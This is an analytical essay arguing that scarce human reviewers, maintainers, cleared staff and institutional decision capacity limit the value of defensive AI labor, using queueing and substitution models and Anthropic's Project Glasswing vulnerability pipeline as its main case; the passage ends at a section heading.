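# Scarce human oversight and trusted staff as limits on defensive AI labor

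## Defensive work by AI and the people it still depends on

AI labor is work that a person would have to do if an AI system didn't. It is most naturally measured in finished tasks, such as a working program or a correct report of a security hole. Defensive AI labor is AI labor that people use to reduce a danger, such as by fixing software flaws before criminals use them, watching for outbreaks of dangerous disease, or working out how to keep AI systems themselves under control.

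In late 2026 the supply of defensive AI labor is large and growing fast, but much of its output doesn't protect anyone immediately. A report of a security flaw, for example, helps only after someone confirms the flaw, fixes the code and installs the fix on the machines that run it. Some of these steps require skill, while others require permission to see secret material or authority to change a system that other people rely on.

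### How much AI labor there is

Most defensive AI labor comes from agents. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) defines an agent as an AI system with some autonomy in performing goal-directed tasks, especially over time. In practice, a person gives the agent an assignment, and it reads files, runs programs and corrects its own mistakes until it has a result.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates the expert's time for each task, has an AI agent attempt the tasks, and fits a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1) that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*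 reported a horizon of about twelve hours on software tasks for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about five for an Anthropic model released two and a half months earlier. The twelve-hour estimate had a wide uncertainty range, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to tell strong models apart.

METR added longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 50% horizon is the task length at which half the attempts fail, so anyone who wants to use the output has to check which attempts succeeded.

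Success also varies a good deal with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The same agents handle 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (running a trained model).

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied how people used OpenAI's agent tool Codex in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who handed over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Agents also direct other agents. One tool that Anthropic offers to security teams maps a codebase, launches subordinate agents to scan it, sorts what they find and drafts the reports.

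Anthropic may be the most extreme workplace on record in its use of AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Agent hours are a poor measure of finished work, since an agent can do a great deal in an hour or nothing at all, but the study also found that employees produced more code and closed more sales as they adopted the tools. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck for agent output. Few other organizations have gone this far, so the ratio is better treated as an early sign of what is coming than as a description of the current economy.

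### Three kinds of defensive work

Securing software has by far the best public record. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on a program that gives selected organizations a model with strong hacking skills so that they can fix their own systems, one example is Mozilla. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. (A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit.)

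Published work on biological threats consists more of plans. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes screening systems that would stop malicious buyers from synthesizing new pandemic viruses, and surveillance that would detect a spreading virus early enough to contain it. AI systems can also help design vaccines and drugs, though much work remains after the design stage before anyone can receive a dose.

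The third kind of defensive work is AI safety research, which includes alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control (preventing harm even from a model whose goals are bad). Forethought is hopeful that if AI systems can do this research early enough, an apparently impossible problem might become "just an issue of devoting enough compute to it". This assumes that people or machines can tell good safety research from bad as fast as AI systems produce it.

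### From discovery to installed patch

The points where defensive work depends on people are clearest in software, because security workers have written down the steps for handling a flaw. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates this work, lists them as discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. A flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use to protect their connections, went through these steps in the spring of 2026. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the digital certificates that devices use to recognize genuine websites, and so set up a fake bank site that looked real.

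Claude, Anthropic's AI, found the flaw on March 26, according to Anthropic's record, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*. At this stage a finding is only a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. People choose which code to scan, but discovery can otherwise run without them.

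The next step is triage, which means checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether it is already known. Anthropic usually gives this job to one of six outside security firms, whose staff reproduce the problem and write a report, but Anthropic's own security team did it for wolfSSL. In CERT/CC's process, the recipient validates the flaw after it is reported, so Anthropic's procedure adds a human check before that one. Anthropic has reason to take this extra care because open-source maintainers, the people responsible for the software and often unpaid volunteers, have been receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports.

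Anthropic sent the wolfSSL report privately on March 26, and the maintainer acknowledged it the same day. The fixed version, wolfSSL 5.9.1, came out on April 8, and the notice credited Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini (Openwall, 2026). Thirteen days is close to the two-week average that Anthropic gives for serious bugs. Anthropic's report included a proposed patch, so writing a first fix is unlikely to account for the whole interval. The maintainers had to check that a change to security code broke nothing else, and they released it together with many other fixes.

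On April 21, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in MITRE's *CVE-2026-5194*, the flaw's entry in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities, that it knew of no exploitation, and it rated the possible technical impact as total. Anthropic did not publish its full account until June 2, eight weeks after the patch. By convention, finders wait 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from a patch if one comes sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn the details. For serious flaws reported to maintainers from January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the wait, normally giving maintainers 30 days before the company shares details with defenders.

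A patch protects users only once it is installed, and installation is the hardest step to observe. Companies that build wolfSSL into their products must each add the new version to their firmware (the software inside a device) and send it out, and in many cases the owner must then accept the update. In *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), published on a small security news site, CipherWatch expects most of the hundreds of manufacturers to do this on their own schedule, "if at all". The article gives no count, but it is clear how these steps could delay installation. Anthropic's timeline has no entry for installation, and the company warns that a patch counted in its statistics may not have reached many users.

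### Four human inputs

The people along this route contribute different things, and the same differences appear in biology and in AI safety.

A reviewer checks AI output against an existing standard. One example is an analyst who reruns the reported attack to see whether wolfSSL accepts the forged certificate. Any competent colleague who followed the same steps should get the same answer, so the main shortage is of working hours.

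A domain expert knows a field well enough to judge a result for which no routine test exists. In METR's November update, for example, evaluators asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs without an answer key. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A person has to understand what the field is trying to measure and how earlier attempts went wrong to see that a proposed test is useless. Peter McCrory of Anthropic makes a similar point about ordinary work in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). He says Claude can assemble an overview of research in minutes, but the overview's value depends on the reader's expertise in evaluating it.

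Cleared or trusted staff have permission to see the material. A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may handle classified information. If an AI system finds a flaw in the radio software of a military aircraft, even the best analyst cannot open the report without a clearance, even if checking the flaw would take only an afternoon. Companies have similar arrangements on a smaller scale. Anthropic, for instance, verifies security professionals before letting them use its models without certain safeguards against hacking.

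An institution's decision capacity is the number of authorized decisions it can make and carry out in a given time. At one bank, Anthropic's model helped detect a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer in time to prevent it. The model could flag the payment, and an outside fraud expert could have agreed with the warning, but the authority to stop a customer's payment belonged to the bank.

One person can supply all four inputs. The maintainer of a small open-source project checks the report, judges whether the fix is sound, keeps the flaw secret in the meantime and decides when to release the fix. This makes such projects quick when the maintainer has time but fragile otherwise. In a large government system, the four inputs may come from separate offices, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. Economists call such inputs complements because each is useful only with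 the others.

### Limits that more people would not lift

The cost of computing power and the time needed for biological experiments also slow defensive work. Withers, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that the strongest AI abilities may become so expensive to run that defenders cannot afford to apply them to everything they must protect, while an attacker can still pay to probe a single weak spot. In biology, cells take time to grow, and a vaccine trial has to follow volunteers long enough to see whether they fall ill.

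A delay is due to a human limit if one more qualified and authorized person would get the work done sooner. That person would help clear a backlog of unchecked security reports, but wouldn't make a cell culture grow faster. Many real delays have both human and other causes. A vaccine reaches the public only after a trial, which can't be rushed, and a regulator's decision, which more staff might speed up. Counting the whole delay as a shortage of people would overstate the human bottleneck.

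The line between the two can also move. A check that needs a person in 2026 may not need one in 2028, and computing power then becomes the limit on that step. But an institution keeps its authority to decide until it chooses to give it away, no matter how good the machines are.

### The thesis and two questions

The thesis is that shortages of reviewers, experts, trusted staff and institutional decisions now limit much of what defensive AI labor achieves, so more AI output adds little protection by itself. The evidence for software is direct, but it comes from one company's program. Anthropic (2026) describes independent human triage as the "rate limiting step" in its reporting of flaws. By November 2, its models had produced 37,966 candidates, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376. Biology and AI safety research need separate evidence, since they may not follow the same pattern. Forethought's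 hope that computing power might be enough for safety research is a serious alternative.

If the thesis holds, timing matters a great deal. The strongest defensive AI may arrive late, perhaps only weeks before attackers have something equivalent. Can a sudden increase in AI labor make up for the lost time, or does the work have to wait for the same few people?

The other question is whether spending early on training, clearances and faster institutions would relieve the shortages. Experts take a long time to train, which is a reason to start now. But if AI systems learn to do the checking before the new people are ready, some of that money will have been misspent.

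## How a shortage of people limits the output of abundant AI labor

A shortage of people can limit what AI achieves, as in this invented example. A security team has an AI system that reports 1,000 candidate flaws a week, and a person needs four hours to check each one. The team's ten reviewers, working 40 hours each, can check 100 candidates a week. If half of those are real, the team ends the week with 50 confirmed flaws and 900 more unchecked reports than it started with.

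### A pipeline with one slow stage

More generally, suppose AI produces *a* candidates a week, each candidate needs *h* hours of checking, and the reviewers have *H* hours between them. They can check at most H/h candidates, and they can't check more than arrive. If a share *v* of the candidates is valid, then each week

usable output = v × min(a, H/h)

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. When a is larger than H/h, the backlog grows by a − H/h a week. The unreviewed candidates in Anthropic's program are a backlog of this kind.

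If the AI system doubles its output to 2,000 candidates a week, the team still confirms 50 flaws, and the backlog grows by 1,900 instead of 900. One more reviewer would raise the number of confirmed flaws to 55. More AI labor becomes useful again only when the team has 200 reviewers, enough to check all 2,000 candidates.

Better AI can help even while people are the bottleneck, although producing more candidates of the same quality does not. If the model discards its own weak reports, so that 90% of the candidates people check are real, the same 400 hours yield 90 confirmed flaws. If it instead supplies a working demonstration of each attack, and this cuts the checking time from four hours to one, reviewers can check 400 candidates and confirm 200 flaws.

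Even that is a little too strong, because the formula treats all candidates as alike. Suppose reviewers can check 100 candidates a week, 5% of candidates describe critical flaws, and the model can reliably pick these out. With 1,000 candidates, reviewers check the 50 critical ones first and then 50 lesser ones. With 2,000, they can spend the whole week on 100 critical ones, so doubling the AI labor doubles the critical findings. With 4,000, there are 200 critical candidates but still only 100 checks, so review capacity is the limit again. A surplus of candidates therefore helps a team that can rank them well before anyone checks them.

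Most defenses require several stages in sequence, and the slowest stage limits overall throughput. If maintainers can release only 20 fixes a week, 50 confirmed flaws are already more than they can fix in a week. Hiring more reviewers would then only move the backlog from the reviewers to the maintainers.

### Amdahl's law

A similar limit applies to the time that a single job takes. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If a share *p* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest stays at its old speed, the whole job goes

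1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take a security fix that used to need 40 hours of work, and suppose AI can speed up 36 of those hours, or 90%. If AI does its part ten times faster, the job takes 7.6 hours, which is 5.3 times faster than before. If AI does its part a hundred times faster, the job takes about 4.4 hours. Even if the AI's part took no time at all, the other four hours would remain, so the whole job can get at most 10 times faster.

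Most defenders would be very happy with a tenfold speedup, and the limit starts to matter only once they have most of that gain. At that point, increasing the speedup of the AI's part from a hundredfold to a thousandfold saves only about 20 minutes, while halving the human part saves two hours and raises the maximum overall speedup from tenfold to twentyfold.

AI can increase the human part of the work, because someone has to read and check the new output. Amdahl's law assumes that this part stays the same size.

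### Queues

Delays build up well before a team reaches its capacity, because reports come in bursts and some take much longer to check than others. The pipeline formula leaves out this variation, so it shows no backlog as long as the team can check reports faster than they arrive.

Suppose a team can handle an average of 10 items a week and items arrive at random. In the simplest standard model of a queue, which also assumes that checking times vary at random, the average time an item spends in the system is

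1 / (capacity − arrivals)

weeks, including the check itself. With 5 arrivals a week, that is a little over a day. With 9 arrivals it is 1 week, and with 9.9 it is 10 weeks. A 10% increase in arrivals, from 9 to 9.9, thus makes the delay ten times as long. At 10 arrivals or more, the delay grows without limit.

Reviewers can't save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one. A team that can review 10 reports a week and receives 9.9 has spare capacity for only 0.1 of a report each week. If ten extra reports arrive at once, the team needs about 100 weeks on average to clear the backlog.

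While a security report waits, attackers may find and use the same flaw. Teams can take the most serious reports first, but the others then wait longer. Spare capacity is a better remedy, and even a little can shorten delays considerably. If 9.9 reports arrive each week, raising weekly capacity from 10 reports to 11 cuts the average delay from ten weeks to less than one. A team whose reviewers are busy 99% of the time would cope poorly with a sudden increase in AI findings, even if it looks efficient.

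### How far AI can substitute for people

The pipeline formula assumes that no amount of AI labor can replace an hour of checking. Economists use a more general formula that leaves this open. If *A* is the quantity of AI labor, *H* the quantity of human labor and *Y* the output, then

Y = (αA^ρ + (1 − α)H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight of AI labor in the work is α, between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ, at most 1, measures how easily AI can replace people. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead. This elasticity is below 1 when ρ is negative and above 1 when ρ is positive.

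The table gives the output for α = 0.5 when human labor stays at 1 and AI labor grows.

| ρ | AI labor = 1 | AI labor = 3 | AI labor = 100 | Unlimited AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely negative (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 30 | No ceiling |

With ρ = −1, unlimited AI labor only doubles output, and any further increase requires more people. With ρ above 0, output has no ceiling, and AI produces some output even without people. With ρ = 0, output also has no ceiling, but it is zero without people.

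Both earlier limits are special cases of this formula. The formula approaches the pipeline's minimum as ρ becomes extremely negative. When ρ = −1, it gives Amdahl's law, where α is the share of the job that AI can speed up and A/H is the speedup of that share.

The dispute over human bottlenecks is therefore mostly about ρ, which measures how far AI can substitute for people. The exact value of ρ matters as well as its sign. With ρ = −0.1, output still has a ceiling, but that ceiling is 1,024 times the starting output, too high to matter in practice.

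It is hard to estimate ρ from what organizations have experienced so far. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026). Workdays are a crude measure of AI labor, but if we take the ratio at face value, the table's column for three units of AI labor applies. Output there is 1.5 for ρ = −1 and 1.9 for ρ = 0.5, a difference nobody could reliably detect in a real organization, where many other things change at the same time. At a hundred to one, the outputs would be 2 and 30. A company may therefore benefit greatly from AI for a few years without learning whether a shortage of people will soon limit its output.

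### Weak links

Much of the current debate goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), which starts from an observation the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Industries whose productivity rises quickly tend to shrink as a share of the economy while those that improve slowly take up more of it, so growth comes to depend on whatever is essential and hard to improve.

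Aghion and colleagues modeled production as many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. They call this a "weak link" production function because the tasks with the least output hold back the total. As machines take over more tasks, the tasks people still do become the weak links. In research, a single round of automation then raises the output of ideas, but the number of researchers still limits how fast that output can grow afterwards.

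One reason given for assuming an elasticity below 1 is that with a higher value, researchers would not be a necessary input, and accumulating ordinary capital would be enough to make growth explode. That is a sensible inference from an economy in which machines could not do research on their own, but it is weaker evidence about an economy in which they can.

Growth can also continue despite weak links. In one version of the model, it does so because machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, which lets a fixed number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. The same could happen in a security team. If AI takes over reproducing crashes, for example, reviewers have more time to judge how serious each one is.

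Jones and Tonetti (2026) have since tried to quantify this argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. This implies that most of the benefit came from moving more tasks from people to machines. If defensive work is similar, a lab that already has a good flaw-finder would gain more by automating the next step than by improving the flaw-finder.

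Jones and Tonetti also simulated future economic growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. The results depend heavily on the speed of automation, and the figures are preliminary.

Jones (2026) argues in the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because nearly all of them have to be removed before growth takes off, but may make its dangers arrive sooner. Someone who wants to do harm with a superhuman hacking model only needs to break one important link, such as the financial system. If that is right, abundant AI labor helps attackers sooner than defenders, since an attacker can succeed without waiting for anyone to review or approve the work.

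### Checking as the weak link

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human verification ultimately limits how much useful work AI agents can do. They divide labor into measurable work, whose success a metric can capture, and non-measurable work, which includes steering AI agents and checking what no metric covers. Agents can do enormous quantities of measurable work, but any output beyond what people can verify is waste or hidden risk.

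One way to measure human capacity is to multiply hours by experience. An hour from an expert is worth more than an hour from a novice, and because experience takes years to build, an employer can't increase this capacity quickly by hiring. The number of agents also matters, because a person who can judge the work of one agent may be unable to judge the work of a hundred running at the same time.

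Suppose agents do 100 times as much work, but people can verify only 5% of it instead of 50%. Verified work then rises only tenfold. If measurable and non-measurable work have equal weight and human input stays the same, total effective labor rises about 3.2 times (ignoring the measurable work that people still do themselves).

Catalini and colleagues describe verification as a strict cap on the value of AI output, but their formula has no ceiling because it combines the two kinds of labor with an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 (ρ = 0). The constraint comes instead from a fall in the share of work that is verifiable, which they expect because computing keeps getting cheaper while human attention does not. This forecast is plausible for long, complicated assignments, but it could fail if tools make AI output much easier to check.

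They also write that if AI automates 99% of execution, the remaining 1% of human oversight will still limit the whole process. Under Amdahl's law, the process could become up to a hundred times faster. The limit would matter little to a defender with that speedup unless attackers had gained even more.

Catalini and colleagues also discuss the opposite position, held by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In his 2025 model, AI eventually does every task that growth depends on, including any checking that growth requires. Output then follows computing power, and human labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo's model describes an end state, so even if it is correct, a shortage of people could still limit output during the years that matter most to defenders. Whether it does depends largely on how soon AI can do the checking itself.

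### How shortages correct themselves

One objection is that shortages don't last. When reviewers are scarce, their pay rises, more people train for the work, and employers look for ways to need fewer of them.

The weak-link models already include this kind of substitution. In Jones and Tonetti's version, a firm hands a task to machines as soon as they can do it more cheaply than people. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, a four-hour check costs $400, and no firm would buy an equally good automated check for $500. If the shortage raises the reviewer's pay to $200 an hour, the human check costs $800 and the automated one is cheaper. AI can therefore replace people more easily in the long run than a formula with a fixed list of human tasks suggests.

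Many of Jones's critics disagree with him about how quickly this happens. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, calls much of his reasoning sensible but predicts earlier automation and growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to how seriously economists take production bottlenecks.

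At Anthropic, where agents produce more than employees can read, Wilmers and colleagues found that staff have turned to what they call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. Hiring managers there now put more weight on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. Training people to use AI may also help. In a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, improvements in AI raise research productivity more when a larger share of scientists are expert in using it. In the model, human judgment is still indispensable for some tasks, especially where data are sparse.

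However, the reply is weaker for defense than for ordinary business. Volunteer maintainers have no wage to raise, and most people protected by a fix never pay the person who checked it. A government can offer cleared analysts more money, but new recruits still have to wait for their background investigations. Higher pay can also take years to produce experienced reviewers, which is too slow if attackers get the same AI in a few months.

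### Evidence from scientists

Scientific research is a useful test of these arguments because AI has made ideas and analysis easier to produce there too. For *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

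Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

The pipeline formula predicts a growing backlog when ideas arrive faster than anyone can test them. But a hypothesis may go untested for lack of equipment, money or a cell culture as well as for lack of a scientist, so the survey is better evidence for bottlenecks in general than for a shortage of people. A backlog can also grow while science speeds up. If a laboratory used to test all of its 10 ideas and now tests 15 out of 30, it has a backlog but produces 50% more results.

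More than half of the scientists did not report a growing backlog, perhaps because results are easier to test in some fields than in others. Codreanu told Hall that the work of checking varies a great deal. Formal rules are enough to check a mathematical proof, while a predicted protein function needs a laboratory test. The sample may also be unrepresentative because participants came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be more common.

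Usage records suggest that scientists still supervise AI a good deal. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up to ask for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise. This fits the idea that expert attention is a complement to AI, although a follow-up question takes much less time than an independent check.

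Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, is a lead author of Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which includes scenarios for how much AI could speed up research. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with current AI and rises at most 15 to 16 times if AI takes over every step that isn't physical. By Amdahl's law, a sixteenfold ceiling would mean that about 6% of the work stays at its old speed. In these scenarios, which aren't forecasts, the remaining limit is physical work, so adding reviewers wouldn't remove it.

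The best causal evidence comes from a randomized trial, Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). The trial gave 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents two months of free access to Claude Code. They used AI more than the control group did for several tasks, including data analysis (42% against 35%) and checking whether their results held up (39% against 28%). After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers.

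This pattern could mean that AI sped up the early stages of research but left a later bottleneck in place. It could also mean that the papers weren't finished yet, since a social science project often takes more than six months. A later follow-up could separate the two explanations. If the extra projects become extra papers, the gap was mostly a delay.

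## Reviewers who check AI findings before anyone acts on them

Review capacity is the number of findings that people can check to a given standard in a given time. It depends on how many reviewers there are, how long each check takes and how strict the standard is. An analyst who only has to confirm that a program crashes can check more reports in a day than one who must also work out whether an attacker could exploit the crash.

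Project Glasswing is the best available test of how much review capacity matters, because Anthropic publishes counts for each stage of the work. The program began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. About 50 partner organizations use the model on their own software, while Anthropic scans open-source projects. The detailed counts cover only the open-source scans and include findings by other Claude models.

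### From candidates to patches

The November figures in the table come from Anthropic's public dashboard. Most of the May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, which used counts compiled by Echo, a software security company. The May count of unreviewed reports comes from Anthropic's progress report that month.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | Average gain per week |
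|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 191 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Reported without outside review (part of the row above) | 1,129 | 3,225 | 89 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 93 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

By November, the outside firms had reviewed about one in six candidates. Over the 23 weeks between the two dates, Claude produced about 640 new candidates a week and the firms reviewed about 190, so the number of unreviewed candidates rose from 21,119 to 31,590. To keep up, the firms would have had to review more than three times as many each week.

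If Anthropic stopped scanning, the firms would need a little over three years to clear that backlog at their average pace, or just under three years without the 3,225 findings that maintainers have already received directly. If scanning continues at the same rate, the backlog will grow by about 450 candidates a week.

The number of candidates has recently grown much faster than the averages suggest. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, put the total at 26,153 candidates in early September. About four-fifths of the growth since May came in roughly the last two months, at well over 1,000 candidates a week. Reviewing doesn't seem to have sped up to match. On October 8, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number of reviewed candidates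 at about 6,000, so the firms probably reviewed only a few hundred more by November 2.

As the pipeline formula predicts, the extra scanning in September and October mostly lengthened the queue.

### Which candidates people check first

A three-year queue does less harm if reviewers take the most serious flaws first, and Anthropic's firms try to. Claude rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates in May as high or critical in severity, and Anthropic and its firms had already assessed 1,752 of these. At 190 reviews a week, the firms could have finished the remaining 4,450 by early November if they had worked on nothing else. Claude rated most of the flaws in the queue as less severe.

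How far this helps depends on how well Claude ranks its own findings. Anthropic reports that Claude's severity ratings exactly matched an outside firm's for 88.0% of the 1,868 findings both had rated. But the comparison covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, which lists those it has reported or plans to report and mostly leaves out findings that didn't survive review.

The May figures have no such filter. Of the 1,752 candidates that Claude had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. More than a third therefore didn't belong at the top of the queue, but reviewers still had to spend time on each one.

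Rating a flaw too low is more dangerous than rating it too high, because a serious flaw with a low rating may wait for years. In the ledger comparison, Claude rated 438 findings as medium or low, and the firms raised 38 of them (9%) to high or critical. That rate may not hold for the unreviewed candidates, since the ledger isn't a random sample. But the May count included nearly 17,000 candidates that Claude rated medium or low, and even if only 2% of them are actually high or critical, over 300 serious flaws are near the back of the queue.

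Severity is hard to judge from source code alone. Claude rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. Help Net Security found that Claude's rating differed from the later one for 14 of 27 early Glasswing flaws with entries in the standard catalogue. Claude's rating was too high for 13 of those 14.

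Anthropic's dashboard gives a true positive rate of 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real. By Anthropic's definition, the confirmed findings include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Echo points out that the firms probably didn't receive a random selection of candidates. If they got the most promising ones, accuracy in the rest of the backlog could be well below 94%.

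### The maintainers' queue

Hiring more reviewers would probably not produce many more fixes, because many confirmed flaws are already waiting to be reported. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers had gone through the firms' review. Some of the other 4,147 flaws were already known or not worth reporting, but Anthropic says it is holding many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. In May, 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity were waiting to be reported.

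Reported flaws then wait for maintainers, who had patched 629 of the 5,087 by November, leaving 4,458 open. At 23 patches a week, clearing those would take almost four years, longer than the firms would need to review their much larger backlog of candidates. Anthropic calls human triage the rate-limiting step, which is fair for sending out reviewed reports, but maintainers' time looks like the tighter limit on how many flaws get fixed.

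Several maintainers told Anthropic in the spring that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly to give them time to design patches. Anthropic now considers maintainers' existing load when deciding whom to contact, so part of the delay in reporting is deliberate. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports in May and 71% by November. Recent reports have had less time to get an answer, but the fall is also consistent with maintainers receiving more reports than they can read.

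The two shortages need different kinds of help. A security firm can reproduce a crash in software it has never seen, but a maintainer has to write a fix without breaking thousands of other programs, and learning what those programs rely on takes years of work on the project.

### Why so few patches

When Anthropic published its progress report in May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws the company had reported. Anthropic explained the low count by saying that many reports were still early in the 90-day window before disclosure, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to the load on an "already-overloaded security ecosystem".

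The first reason is now much weaker. By November 2, every report sent before May 22 was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still be open, apart from any duplicates. The second reason still holds to some extent, because Anthropic has to search for unannounced patches itself. The third reason best fits what maintainers have done since.

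VulnCheck reports far fewer fixes, 217, and contrasts this with 37,966 total candidates. It adds that only 15 of the fixes came after early September, while the number of candidates grew by nearly 12,000.

The two counts of fixes are compatible. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's, explains that the public ledger lists 217 of the 629 patched flaws as "fixed". The dashboard's larger number covers every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a patch. The ledger's count is probably lower because Anthropic normally keeps the details of a flaw private until about 45 days after the patch.

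VulnCheck's choice of denominator makes the program look worse than it is. Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about, so the fairer comparison is with the 5,087 reported flaws. Maintainers have patched 12% of those by Anthropic's count, or 4% by VulnCheck's. Both companies have an interest in the answer. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertised its own product at the end of its article, while Anthropic sells the model and runs the program it is reporting on. Even Anthropic's 12% is low enough to support the main complaint that maintainers are fixing flaws far more slowly than the program finds them.

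The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious for a different reason. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), he wrote that it was "weird" that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since publishing a description would help attackers. It partly addresses the problem of trust by publishing a hash of each ledger entry, a string of characters computed from the full record. When the company later reveals the record, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This shows that Anthropic had the finding when it published the hash, but not that the flaw was important. Outsiders still have only Anthropic's count of the unreviewed candidates.

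The low number of patches is less mysterious than Schneier suggested. One stage adds 640 items a week and the last completes 23, so a large gap between findings and fixes is expected even if nearly all the findings are real.

### Companies that fix their own code

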